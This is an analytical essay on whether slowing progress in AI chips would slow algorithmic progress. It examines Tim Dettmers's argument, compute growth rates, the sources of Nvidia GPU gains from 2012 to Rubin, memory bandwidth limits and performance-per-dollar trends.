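# Slowing Hardware Progress and Its Effect on AI Software Progress

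## The argument that slower chips mean slower AI software

Developers improve artificial intelligence (AI) systems in two broad ways. They run more computation, and they find methods that get more out of it. Running more computation requires specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) or close relatives, that do enormous amounts of arithmetic in parallel. Finding better methods is called software progress or algorithmic progress. Forecasters often treat hardware and software progress as separate trends with separate causes. Some writers doubt that they are separate. They think better algorithms come largely from better hardware, so if chips improve more slowly, AI software will too.

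Tim Dettmers makes a recent version of this argument in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025). He works at the research institute Ai2 and specialises in making models run efficiently. The essay is mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything a human can, but it also makes a four-step argument about hardware and software.

1. Chips are nearing their limits. Dettmers holds that GPUs stopped gaining in performance per unit of cost around 2018, and that later gains came from one-off features, such as less precise number formats, which designers cannot add twice.
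2. Steady progress needs exponentially growing resources. One reason is physical: resources take up room, and the more of them engineers gather in one place, the more they get in each other's way. The other concerns ideas. In a mature field most new ideas refine old ones, so each adds less. For years cheaper computation covered the bill, and developers paid roughly linear costs for linear gains. Without better chips the costs themselves turn exponential, and Dettmers gave scaling one or two more years.
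3. Better algorithms also came from better hardware. His example is AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, which its creators could train only because they had worked out how to run its calculations on networked GPUs.
4. Hardware and software will therefore slow together. Dettmers adds that the transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, is already close to physically optimal, so that even a superintelligence could not improve it much.

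Dettmers gives the link from hardware to algorithms the least support of the four. He offers one example and the observation that AI got better while GPUs did. He also warns the largest AI companies that small laboratories such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai might build the best model through research and software, which would turn huge data centres into a liability. This warning is in tension with the link, because that could happen only if software kept improving without much more hardware. Perhaps he means that easy gains remain in some areas, such as the software for serving models to users, while the core design has little room left to improve, but he doesn't say.

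Parts of the argument are older. The economist Robin Hanson suggested in 2013 that algorithms had kept pace with hardware because better hardware let researchers try more ideas, and he predicted that algorithmic gains would slow by a comparable amount once hardware gains did. Brian Chau, writing when GPT-4 was OpenAI's latest release, argued that machine-learning hardware had gained mostly from a one-time move to specialised chips and hand-tuned low-level code, and that such tuning steers researchers towards methods that already run fast. Dettmers also drew a quick reply. In Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), published a week after his essay, the company summarised the view of Dan Fu, its head of kernels research, that developers leave much of the capacity of existing chips unused. The two men later debated the matter on a podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?*

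### Training, compute and algorithmic progress

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. The parameters start at random values. During training, a program feeds in some text, compares the model's prediction with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Researchers call the average error the loss.

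Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying and adding numbers with a fractional part. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Compute is the total computation used for a given purpose. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* calculates the compute in a training run by multiplying the training time, the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, and utilisation, which is the share of that peak a real workload achieves. If a company runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, at 40% utilisation, the run takes about $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

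That figure covers only training compute. Laboratories also need experimental compute to test ideas before committing to a full training run, and more compute to serve users.

The claim that steady progress takes exponential resources has good support here. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a fitted curve in which loss falls towards a floor of 1.7 as compute $C$ rises:

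$$L(C) = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

On this curve, a tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor, and the next removes 30% of what remains. This is a somewhat harsher rule than Dettmers's. The figures in *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, look closer to his rule. The best score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, while the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

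Hardware price-performance is the computation that one dollar buys, measured in FLOP per dollar or FLOP/s per dollar. It can improve even when chips become more expensive. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, Nvidia's H100 of 2022 cost six times as much as its P100 of 2016 but did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Such comparisons need to state the number format, because halving the bits in each number roughly doubles the operations a chip can do per second.

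Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. If an old method needs $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to reach some level and a new one needs $10^{24}$, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 3. The usual measurements also include the effect of better training data, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* attributes much of the gain to data, so the word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading. The paper's best guess for the rate is about tenfold a year, but this is very uncertain, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

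Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated gain from better algorithms. A training run that uses $10^{26}$ FLOP and methods 100 times as efficient as those of a base year has an effective compute of $10^{28}$ FLOP relative to that year. The concept works less well for distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Distillation lets developers reach an existing level of capability with little compute, but it does not make the largest models more capable.

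### The growth identity

Let $P$ be price-performance in FLOP per dollar, $S$ the dollars that go into a training run, and $A$ the accumulated algorithmic gain. Training compute is $P \times S$, so effective compute is

$$E = P \times S \times A$$

In logarithms a product becomes a sum, and the growth rates add:

$$g_E = g_P + g_S + g_A$$

Gundlach and colleagues use yearly growth rates of 1.4× for price-performance and 2.8× for algorithms. They divide the fivefold yearly growth in training compute by 1.4 to get spending growth of about 3.57×. Together, these rates make effective compute grow 14-fold a year. Measured in logarithms, spending accounts for 48% of that growth, algorithms 39% and chips 13%. Because the spending figure is calculated from the estimates for training compute and price-performance, errors in either estimate carry over to it. Still, the newer figures on Epoch AI's dashboard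 fit reasonably well. Training costs there rise 3.5× a year and training compute 5×, which implies about 1.43× for price-performance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives similar rates of roughly 1.3× for hardware and 3× for algorithms.

Chips therefore make a small direct contribution. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, the share of chips drops below a tenth. A slowdown in chips alone would have little direct effect, so its impact depends largely on the indirect effect. In the notation above, Dettmers claims that $g_A$ depends on $g_P$ and $g_S$.

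The identity cannot settle that, because it holds by definition, whatever causes what. Influence may also run the other way, from algorithms to spending on compute, as Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* explains. Better algorithms make AI cheaper, and buyers' response depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily AI can replace other goods. If it is above one, buyers devote a larger share of their spending to AI. In that case, slower algorithmic progress could hold back spending on compute, and the two would fall together for a reason unrelated to chips.

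### Slower chips and slower compute

A slowdown in chips is a fall in $g_P$, while a slowdown in compute is a fall in $g_P + g_S$. Discussions often conflate the two. For example, Dettmers credits past innovation to "improved GPUs and using more GPUs", but using more GPUs depends mostly on spending.

The total computing power of chips sold can grow quickly even when price-performance barely improves. By Epoch AI's estimates, the performance that an average dollar of chip spending bought was nearly flat from 2023 to the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew at about 6× a year in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown at about 2.5× a year since 2024.

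Companies can make up for chips that do not improve by using more of them or by training for longer. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to larger numbers of chips, 33% to longer training and 27% to better chips. Longer training is limited because no company wants to wait years for a model, and more chips cost more money. If price-performance stayed flat, a company that wanted fivefold growth in compute would have to raise its spending fivefold each year instead of 3.57-fold. According to Epoch AI's *Publications* list for November 2026, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. A stall in chip progress would therefore eventually constrain companies through their budgets, and how soon depends on how much investors will pay.

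Compute growth can also slow while chips improve on schedule. If spending on training runs stopped rising, compute growth would fall from 5× a year to 1.4×, a far larger drop than a stall in chip progress could cause by itself.

Forecasters have gone wrong by treating a limit on chips as a limit on compute. Asterisk's article correctly pointed out that memory had improved far more slowly than arithmetic. In its most pessimistic scenario, this gap limited the growth of training compute to a factor of three by 2030 and delayed GPT-5 until 2040, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

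The distinction matters for algorithms because most of the proposed links depend on total compute. A researcher who needs a bigger experiment can run it on better chips or on more of them. Chip design is the exception, because it can favour some methods over others regardless of how many chips a laboratory owns.

### How strong the claim is

People who agree that algorithms depend on hardware may still disagree widely about how much. Without hardware gains, algorithmic progress would stop on the strongest reading, slow in proportion on a middle reading, and slow a little on a weak one. The table applies each reading to the rates of Gundlach and colleagues, assuming that price-performance stops improving while spending keeps growing 3.57× a year. For the weak reading, it cuts the logarithmic growth rate of algorithms by a tenth, an arbitrary figure.

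| Case | Algorithmic gain per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Time to grow a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips keep improving | 2.8× | 14× | 21 months |
| Chips stall, algorithms unaffected | 2.8× | 10× | 24 months |
| Chips stall, algorithms slow a little | 2.5× | 9× | 25 months |
| Chips stall, algorithms slow in proportion to compute | 2.3× | 8× | 26 months |
| Chips stall, algorithms stop | none | 3.6× | 43 months |

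Only the last case looks like the end of rapid progress. The proportional case is mild because the table ties algorithmic progress to compute, and compute still grows 3.57× a year when chips stall. If algorithmic progress were tied to price-performance alone, it would stop when chips stall, as in the last row. Anyone arguing for that harsher assumption would have to explain why a better chip helps researchers in a way that two older chips do not.

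The readings differ much more if spending stops growing while chips keep improving. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, algorithms would gain only about 1.2× a year, and effective compute would grow 1.7× a year. Under the weak reading, effective compute would still grow 3.5× a year.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) takes a position between the weak and proportional positions. He calls hardware and algorithms complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable, and he thinks the largest past advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and verify. He expects hardware limits to slow progress but not halt it, because some improvements work at any scale.

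If hardware stopped improving, laboratories would keep their existing chips and could run as many experiments next year as they ran this year, which is easy to miss when discussing growth rates. On the strongest reading of the argument, algorithmic progress would still stop, which would require those experiments to turn up nothing useful. That could happen if researchers had already tried every idea that fits within the existing computing budget, or if the remaining good ideas helped only in training runs larger than anyone could afford.

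## Where the gains in AI chips come from, and which can be repeated

Dettmers lists six one-off features that he thinks account for the gains in GPUs since their supposed peak in 2018: 16-bit numbers, units that multiply whole matrices (Nvidia calls them tensor cores), high-bandwidth memory, a unit that moves blocks of data around the chip, 8-bit numbers and 4-bit numbers. He still expects some gains from better memory and better racks, the cabinets that join dozens of GPUs into one machine. But he thinks rack-level gains will run out in 2026 or 2027.

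In *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, breaks down the same history by source. He compares an Nvidia chip from 2012 with the Blackwell B200 from 2024, which was about 5,000 times as fast at inference (running a trained model). The shares in the table are logarithmic, as in the growth identity above.

| Source of gain | Factor | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
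| Fewer bits per number | 32 | 41% |
| Instructions that do more work, mainly matrix units | 12.5 | 30% |
| Smaller transistors | 3 | 13% |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2 | 8% |
| Two pieces of silicon instead of one | 2 | 8% |

The 5,000-fold figure overstates the improvement, because it compares 32-bit operations in 2012 with 4-bit operations in 2024 and counts multiplications by zero that the newer chip skips. Energy efficiency rose 1,250-fold, so the newer chip draws about four times as much power. Still, the breakdown mostly supports Dettmers, because nearly 80% of the growth came from number formats, matrix units and sparsity, which all have natural limits.

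Dettmers's dates fit less well. Dally (2026), in a lecture for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, dates Nvidia's 16-bit support to about 2015 and its first tensor cores to 2017, so the first two features on Dettmers's list arrived before the supposed peak. Growth after 2018 was also larger than the list explains. The fastest 2018 chip in Dally's chart did 261 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and the B200 does 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. If 4-bit numbers, sparsity and the second piece of silicon each account for a factor of two, a factor of almost ten remains. Some of that came from higher power. These figures also don't measure cost, which the next section covers.

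### Smaller transistors and more silicon

A transistor is an electrical switch. Smaller transistors use less energy per switch and let designers fit more arithmetic units on a chip. Shrinking them also used to make chips run faster, but Asterisk notes that clock speeds have been flat since 2004. The gain now comes from doing more operations in parallel within a given power budget.

Between 2012 and 2024, AI chips moved from a manufacturing process called "28 nanometre" to one called "4 nanometre". Dally regards these names as partly made up. The spacing of the metal wires, which he thinks matters most, shrank a little less than threefold, rather than the sevenfold the names suggest. He credits the change of process with a threefold gain in performance per watt, or about 10% a year.

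Transistors have kept shrinking since then. According to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, Nvidia's newest GPU, Rubin, uses a 3-nanometre process from the manufacturer TSMC. Tech Briefs' *CES 2026* (2026) reports that Rubin has 336 billion transistors, 1.6 times Blackwell's 208 billion. In the industry figures that Asterisk cites, however, the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and later rose. A chip with 1.6 times the transistors may therefore cost at least 1.6 times as much to make.

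Physics limits how far the shrinking can go. The gate is the part of a transistor that turns the current on and off. As gates shrink, the energy needed to flip them falls, and once it comes close to the energy of random heat motion the transistor switches by accident. Asterisk cites a 2015 estimate that this happens at a gate length of 4 to 5 nanometres, and expected the industry to get there by about 2030. (A "3-nanometre" process has not passed this point, because the name does not describe the gate.)

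Printing the circuits is also getting harder. Factories project patterns onto silicon with ultraviolet light, and light cannot easily print details much smaller than half its wavelength. X-rays have shorter wavelengths, but they knock electrons loose in whatever they hit, which blurs the pattern. Paolo Gargini, who chairs the semiconductor industry's international roadmap for devices, predicted that printing with light would reach its limits around 2029. If transistors kept improving until 2030 at the rate Dally measured, chips would gain only about another 1.4× in energy efficiency.

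There are ways around these limits, but none is certain to work. A team at Tsinghua University claims to have made a 0.34-nanometre transistor from other materials, but factories would have to produce hundreds of billions of them on every chip. Manufacturers can also stack transistors in layers, and Asterisk reported that Intel was promising ten times the density by 2030. But stacking doesn't reduce the energy each operation uses, so heat becomes the problem.

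The physical limit on energy per operation is much further away. At room temperature, erasing one bit must release at least about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, known as Landauer's limit. In one of its comparisons, Nvidia's datasheet *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* (2026) assumes 1,800 watts for each Rubin GPU, which can do $3.5 \times 10^{16}$ 4-bit operations per second. That is about $5 \times 10^{-14}$ joules per operation, some 18 million times the limit. The real gap is smaller because each operation handles many bits and a reliable switch needs energy well above thermal noise.

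A test chip gives a more practical idea of how much energy efficiency can still improve. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, reported a small research accelerator, built on a 5-nanometre process, that did 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per second per watt. Rubin does about 19 trillion, based on the figures above. The comparison favours the test chip, which ran at very low voltage on inputs that were half zeros and did not power a full GPU's memory and links. But it still suggests that transistors don't determine the energy use of today's GPUs.

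Designers can also use more silicon. A chipmaking machine can print only a limited area at once, and the largest GPUs already fill it. For Blackwell, Nvidia therefore joined two full-size pieces of silicon, called dies, with a link fast enough for software to treat them as one GPU. Dally said that Nvidia "kind of cheated a little bit" here, and that the gain for a single die was really 2,500-fold. Nvidia could join four or eight dies in the same way. However, each die has to be made and powered, so a GPU with two dies is much like two GPUs with an unusually good connection, and adding dies does little for price-performance. Rubin also has two dies, so none of its gain over Blackwell came from adding dies.

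### Matrix units and sparsity

Before a GPU can do any arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers involved. By Dally's figures, scaled to an old 45-nanometre process, this uses about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third takes 1.5 picojoules. If a GPU does just one such operation per instruction, about 95% of the energy goes to overhead.

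Chip designers can reduce overhead as a share of total energy by making each instruction do more arithmetic. One early instruction did four multiplications and four additions, which together used 6 picojoules, and this cut the overhead to 83% of the total. The first tensor cores multiplied two four-by-four matrices and added the result to a third, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. That arithmetic used 110 picojoules, and the overhead fell to about 21%. Dally estimates that it is about 11% in current GPUs.

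Dettmers is clearly right about this item on his list, because the gain is nearly used up. If engineers removed all the remaining overhead, a chip could do only about 12% more arithmetic with the same energy.

Many parameters in a trained network are close to zero and contribute little, so sparsity saves work by skipping them. But gaps in random places disrupt the regular flow of numbers through the hardware, and Dally spent four or five years on the problem. The method that worked imposes a pattern by keeping at most two of every four parameters. Developers retrain the model so that the remaining parameters make up for the loss, then pack them together. The hardware can then handle twice as many parameters in the same time.

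To double the gain again, developers would have to discard three of every four parameters, and a model may not work well without them. Rubin's designers have instead tried to make the existing speed-up easier to get. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports Nvidia's claim that most models can use Rubin's version of the technique without changes or retraining. If the claim holds, more users will get a speed-up that earlier chips already offered in theory.

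### Fewer bits per number

Halving the bits per number lets memory and wires carry twice as many numbers per second. It also cuts the energy needed for multiplication to about a quarter. A multiplier combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, as in long multiplication, so the work grows with the square of the number of digits. In Dally's figures, multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers takes 3.1 picojoules and multiplying two 8-bit ones takes 0.2.

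Despite this, halving the number of bits usually only doubles a chip's speed. Nvidia's H100, for instance, does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 2,000 trillion 8-bit ones. The likely reason is that the rest of the chip improves less than the multipliers. The resources needed to add numbers and move data fall roughly in proportion to the number of bits. In Dally's breakdown, the steps from 32 to 16 bits and from 16 to 8 each contribute about 4×, but the step from 8 to 4 contributes only 2×.

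Designers can't keep halving the number of bits, because the numbers become too inaccurate. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the chip has to round everything to the nearest of them. In Dally's examples, the worst rounding error is 33% with 4-bit whole numbers and 13% with 4-bit floating-point numbers. Nvidia uses two methods to make its 4-bit format, NVFP4, accurate enough.

- **Clipping.** Most numbers in a network lie near zero, with a few far out. If the 16 values have to stretch across the full range, most of them fall where there is hardly anything to represent. Cutting off the extremes introduces some error, but it lets the values sit closer together where they are needed. With the best cut-off, four bits come close to the accuracy of six.
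- **Scaling in small groups.** Every 16 numbers share an 8-bit factor that fits the 16 available values to that group. The factor adds half a bit per number, so an NVFP4 number really takes up 4.5 bits.

At two bits, both methods would have to compensate for a much greater loss of precision, because each number could take only four values. The shared factor would also add 25% to the storage instead of 12.5%. Designers have halved the number of bits three times to get from 32 to 4, and they can halve it only twice more before reaching a single bit. Even if models stayed accurate and each halving doubled the speed, those two steps would make chips only four times as fast.

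Dettmers, who has published research on which low-precision formats work best, thinks any further change will only trade memory use against computing speed. Dally expects formats to use "quite a bit less than four bits". He points out that a code can average less than one bit per value when some values are much more common than others. But a chip would presumably have to unpack such a code before multiplying, so the main saving would be in memory, which looks a lot like the trade-off Dettmers describes. Dally also concedes that the step after 4 bits will be harder than the early ones, though he still sees "room for a bunch of doublings". He works for the company that sells the chips and says he can't discuss some of its plans for them.

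### Why arithmetic outruns memory

Arithmetic units are useless without numbers to work on, and most of a model's numbers sit in separate memory chips. Dally's 2023 slides compare the cost of fetching a 32-bit number from different places, again for the old 45-nanometre process:

| Operation | Energy in picojoules |
|---|---|
| Multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 |
| Read from a small memory beside the arithmetic unit | 5 |
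| Read from a large memory spread across the chip | 50 |
| Read from an external memory chip | 640 |

Distance accounts for most of the difference. Designers build a large on-chip memory out of many small ones, so the storage itself is the same. About 45 of the 50 picojoules go to sending the request across the chip and bringing the data back.

Smaller transistors reduce the energy needed for each multiplication, but the largest chips stay about the same size, so signals still have to travel just as far. Lower precision has a similar effect. Halving the number of bits cuts the energy for a multiplication to a quarter but the energy for moving each number only to half, so movement takes twice as much energy relative to multiplication as before.

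According to Asterisk, arithmetic speed rose 90,000-fold over 20 years, while the rate at which ordinary memory chips deliver data rose only 30-fold. Because of this gap, Dettmers argues that designers could easily build a chip that performs 10 exaFLOP/s ($10^{19}$ FLOP/s) but could not supply it with data fast enough. He adds that memory already takes up almost all of a chip's area.

Engineers can reduce the traffic by using each number many times while it is stored near the arithmetic units. They cut large matrices into blocks, load a block once and do as many calculations as possible with it before fetching the next. This works well when each block is used in many calculations. In one of Nvidia's research accelerators, arithmetic still took the largest share of the energy, at 47%. Some important tasks reuse data very little, however, and a faster arithmetic unit doesn't speed them up.

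### A worked example with Rubin

The roofline model is a simple way to find out whether arithmetic or memory limits a task. Let $F$ be the chip's peak speed in FLOP/s, $B$ its memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and $I$ the number of operations the task does for each byte it fetches. The highest possible speed is then

$$\text{speed} = \min(F,\; I \times B)$$

Nvidia's product page for the Vera Rubin NVL72 lists 35 petaFLOP/s ($3.5 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP/s) for a Rubin GPU at 4-bit precision without sparsity, and a memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second. At those rates, the GPU can do about 1,820 operations in the time it takes to move one byte to or from memory. A task that does fewer operations per byte is limited by memory bandwidth.

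A language model writes its answer in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and must finish one before starting the next. For each token, the chip must read all the parameters the model uses. Suppose a model has 200 billion parameters and uses all of them for each token. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, it takes up 100 gigabytes (ignoring the shared scale factors), which fits in Rubin's memory.

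Reading 100 gigabytes at 19.2 terabytes per second takes 5.2 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes only 0.011 milliseconds, because it requires one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or $4 \times 10^{11}$ operations. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time. A single user gets at most about 190 tokens per second. Raising the chip's peak FLOP/s a hundredfold would not increase that limit.

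Serving several users at once helps because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. With $n$ users, each half-byte parameter takes part in $2n$ operations, or $4n$ operations per byte.

| Users served together | Operations per byte | Speed on Rubin (petaFLOP/s) | Speed if peak arithmetic doubled (petaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 64 | 256 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
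| 456 | 1,824 | 35 | 35 |
| 1,024 | 4,096 | 35 | 70 |

Extra FLOP/s doesn't help below about 456 users. In practice the threshold is higher, because the chip also stores data on each user's conversation, called the KV cache, which users cannot share. Specifications for Rubin's memory bandwidth also differ. Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet lists 22 terabytes per second, which would lower the threshold from 456 to about 400 users.

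Training and reading a long prompt are different because the chip can process many tokens at once. For example, a chip might multiply two square matrices with 8,192 rows each, with their entries stored in 4 bits and the result's entries in 16. If every number crosses the memory link once, this takes about 5,460 operations per byte moved, three times what Rubin needs to keep its arithmetic units busy, so extra FLOP/s still helps. Dettmers's warning about useless FLOP/s therefore applies most to serving models quickly to small groups of users, and much less to the training runs in the growth identity.

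### Faster memory

High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, eases the bottleneck by stacking memory dies and placing the stacks beside the processor. The short distance allows many more connections than an ordinary memory chip has. Dettmers lists HBM among the exhausted features, but he also names better HBM as one of the few improvements still to come. The record better supports his view that HBM can still improve.

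The A100 of 2020 had a memory bandwidth of 2 terabytes per second, according to the MLSys conference slides *DL Chips*. The H100 reached 3.4, Blackwell 8 and Rubin 19.2. Bandwidth thus grew about 46% a year, against roughly 19% a year for ordinary memory in Asterisk's figures. Since 2020, it has roughly kept up with 16-bit arithmetic, which went from 156 operations per byte on the A100 to 208 on Rubin. The gap between arithmetic and bandwidth widened mainly because designers moved to 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, whose arithmetic speeds grew much faster.

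Manufacturers can keep adding layers and connections for a while, but heat makes this harder. Memory loses data faster when it is hot, so the chip has to refresh it more often, which produces more heat. An Asterisk article written when stacks had about 12 layers suggested that heat might rule out taller ones. It also gave the price of the most advanced HBM as $120 per gigabyte, compared with about $3 for ordinary memory. Wider memory may therefore improve a chip's speed much more than its price-performance.

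### Blackwell and Rubin at the same number format

Comparing chips at a fixed number format removes the largest one-off gain. The figures should also all include or all exclude the speedup from sparsity, which comes from skipping zeros. Dally's slides give Blackwell 10 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits and 20 at 4 bits. These figures appear to include a doubling from sparsity, because his breakdown of the 5,000-fold gain does. If so, the figures without sparsity would be 5 and 10. Tom's Hardware describes Rubin's 35 petaFLOP/s as 3.5 times Blackwell's speed, which implies 10 petaFLOP/s for Blackwell and is consistent with the 4-bit figure without sparsity.

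| Chip | 16-bit (petaFLOP/s) | 8-bit (petaFLOP/s) | 4-bit (petaFLOP/s) | Memory (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 0.31 | 0.62 | 1.25 | 2 |
| H100 (2022) | 1 | 2 | not listed | 3.4 |
| Blackwell B200 (2024) | not listed | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| Rubin (2026) | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 19.2 |

The A100's 8-bit and 4-bit figures are for whole numbers, and the rest are for floating-point numbers.

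From Blackwell to Rubin, speed rose 3.5× at both 8 and 4 bits, and neither a new number format nor an extra die explains the gain. On these figures, Dettmers's December 2025 claim that the last generation with significant gains had already come proved wrong within a year.

The 16-bit figures fit his claim better. If Blackwell's 16-bit speed was half its 8-bit speed, as on the A100 and H100, it was about 2.5 petaFLOP/s, and Rubin's gain was only 1.6×, the same as the increase in transistors. Rubin runs more than four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, where earlier chips ran twice as fast. For 8-bit whole numbers, Rubin's datasheet lists only 0.25 quadrillion operations per second, an eighth of the H100's speed. Nvidia seems to have used less of the chip for formats that few customers need and more for low-precision floating point.

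That would make a little more than half of the 3.5× gain, measured in logarithms, another one-off, because designers can remove the same silicon only once. Dettmers's list also omits this source of gains, and his argument requires the list to be complete. Engineers found it in the very next generation. They may not keep finding more, but their success is a reason to distrust a confident claim that none remain.

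The speed of AI chips has risen less per watt than per chip, because newer chips draw more power. The A100 drew 400 watts and the H100 700, and Nvidia assumes 1,800 for Rubin in its comparison. Between 2020 and 2026, 16-bit speed per watt rose about 2.8×, or 19% a year, and 8-bit speed per watt rose about 6×, or 36% a year. If a company had a fixed supply of electricity, its total computing speed would have grown far less than the speed of each chip.

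### Links within a rack

The largest models do not fit on one GPU, so engineers split them across several. They may give each of four GPUs a quarter of a matrix, have it do its part of the multiplication, and then add up the results. The GPUs have to exchange data at every step, so slow links delay the computation. Nvidia speeds up the exchange with faster links and with switches that halve the traffic by adding up the results themselves.

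Each H100 could exchange 0.9 terabytes per second with its neighbours. Blackwell doubled this to 1.8, and the Rubin datasheet lists 3.6, although the later product page gives 3. The number of GPUs in a group rose from 8 in a standard H100 server to 72 in a Blackwell rack, and stayed at 72 in the Rubin rack. Electrical signals fade along copper cables, and Dally explains that engineers had to pack the GPUs tightly to keep the cables short. Larger groups would have to overcome this limit on cable length.

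Nvidia claims that a Rubin rack produces up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a Blackwell rack. Better arithmetic and memory cannot easily account for all of this, so some of it probably comes from the design of the rack. For example, Rubin GPUs can signal to each other more quickly that data has arrived. Nvidia also smooths out swings in power use, and according to ServeTheHome, Nvidia expects this and related measures to allow up to 40% more GPUs on the same power supply. But many of Nvidia's figures are projections, and they depend on which systems are compared. One datasheet chart shows a tenfold gain for a smaller Rubin system, but that system uses sparsity and the Blackwell system it is compared with does not.

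Some rack-level gains are finite. Smoothing recovers power that would otherwise be wasted, so its gains end once no power is wasted. This fits Dettmers's expectation that rack-level gains will end in 2026 or 2027, though it is too early to judge that date. Dally sees more room for improvement. Nvidia's Blackwell systems deliver up to about 250 tokens per second to each user, and he wants 2,500 to 5,000, which he says will take more effective memory bandwidth and shorter delays between chips. Software may supply part of any further gain by using the idle capacity that Together AI identifies.

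## How fast AI hardware is improving, and how much of compute growth it supplies

A chip that works 3.5 times as fast saves a laboratory money only if it costs less than 3.5 times as much. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI divided the total peak performance of the AI chips sold, across 24 types, by what buyers paid for them in constant 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

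To compare performance across number formats, Epoch AI multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the bits in each number. Doubling speed by halving precision therefore doesn't change a chip's score, so the H100 scores the same at 16 bits as at 8. The correction would be incomplete for Rubin, whose speed more than quadruples from 16 bits to 8.

The 49% averages a flat stretch before the middle of 2024, when growth was only 6% a year, with the move to Blackwell, when performance per dollar roughly doubled each year. A three-year series with one big change of generation is a weak guide to the long-run pace. The confidence interval doesn't account for this, because it reflects only how the twelve quarters scatter around the fitted line. Longer series give lower rates. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips reports that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early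 2010s, or 32% a year, which is close to the rate in Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (2024). Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* measures chip speed at a fixed 16-bit format, without adjusting for price, and reports growth of 36% a year, with further gains from matrix units and smaller formats.

These measures are incomplete. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes that purchase prices exclude electricity, cooling and buildings. Epoch AI's newer figures also exclude the cost of the server around the chip, which its older method included by dividing the price of a full eight-GPU server by eight. Peak speed can also understate what buyers gain from better memory, software and links between chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run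 AI agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools, grew 4.6-fold in a year when compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Performance per dollar since 2018

Others had reported a slowdown before Dettmers did. Grace (2017), of the research group AI Impacts, found that computing was taking about twelve years to become ten times cheaper, when it had recently taken four. This means that annual growth in computing per dollar had fallen from 78% to 21%. Grace used theoretical GPU speeds from Wikipedia and a collection of benchmark results, and warned that the numbers conflicted badly.

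Coyle and Hampton's *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023) also found that the cost of computation had fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s. They measured general-purpose processors with benchmarks built on real applications, which are better evidence than theoretical speeds. But they chose 2005 and 2015 in advance as the years when the trend could change, 2015 partly to keep the periods even, so their results can't show precisely when the slowdown began. After accounting for new types of chip and cloud computing, they still concluded that computation was getting cheaper quickly.

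AI chips improved much faster than general hardware in those years. The table converts Epoch AI's figures to a common scale, on which the H100 at its 2025 price scores 1. The A100 and H100 rows use 2023 prices, and the P100 row follows from Epoch AI's estimate that the GB300, a later version of Blackwell, is 37 times as cost-effective as the P100.

| Chip | Year | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
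| P100 | 2016 | 0.06 |
| A100 | 2020 | 0.63 |
| H100 | 2022 | 0.80 |
| GB200 | 2024 | 1.7 |
| GB300 | 2025 | 2.3 |

Performance per dollar rose tenfold in the four years between the P100 and the A100, matching the old pace that Grace thought had ended. Tensor cores, which arrived in 2017, probably explain much of that rise. Performance per dollar then rose 3.7-fold in the five years from the A100 to the GB300, or about 30% a year. Growth therefore slowed around the time of the A100, as Dettmers says, but he is wrong that performance per dollar peaked.

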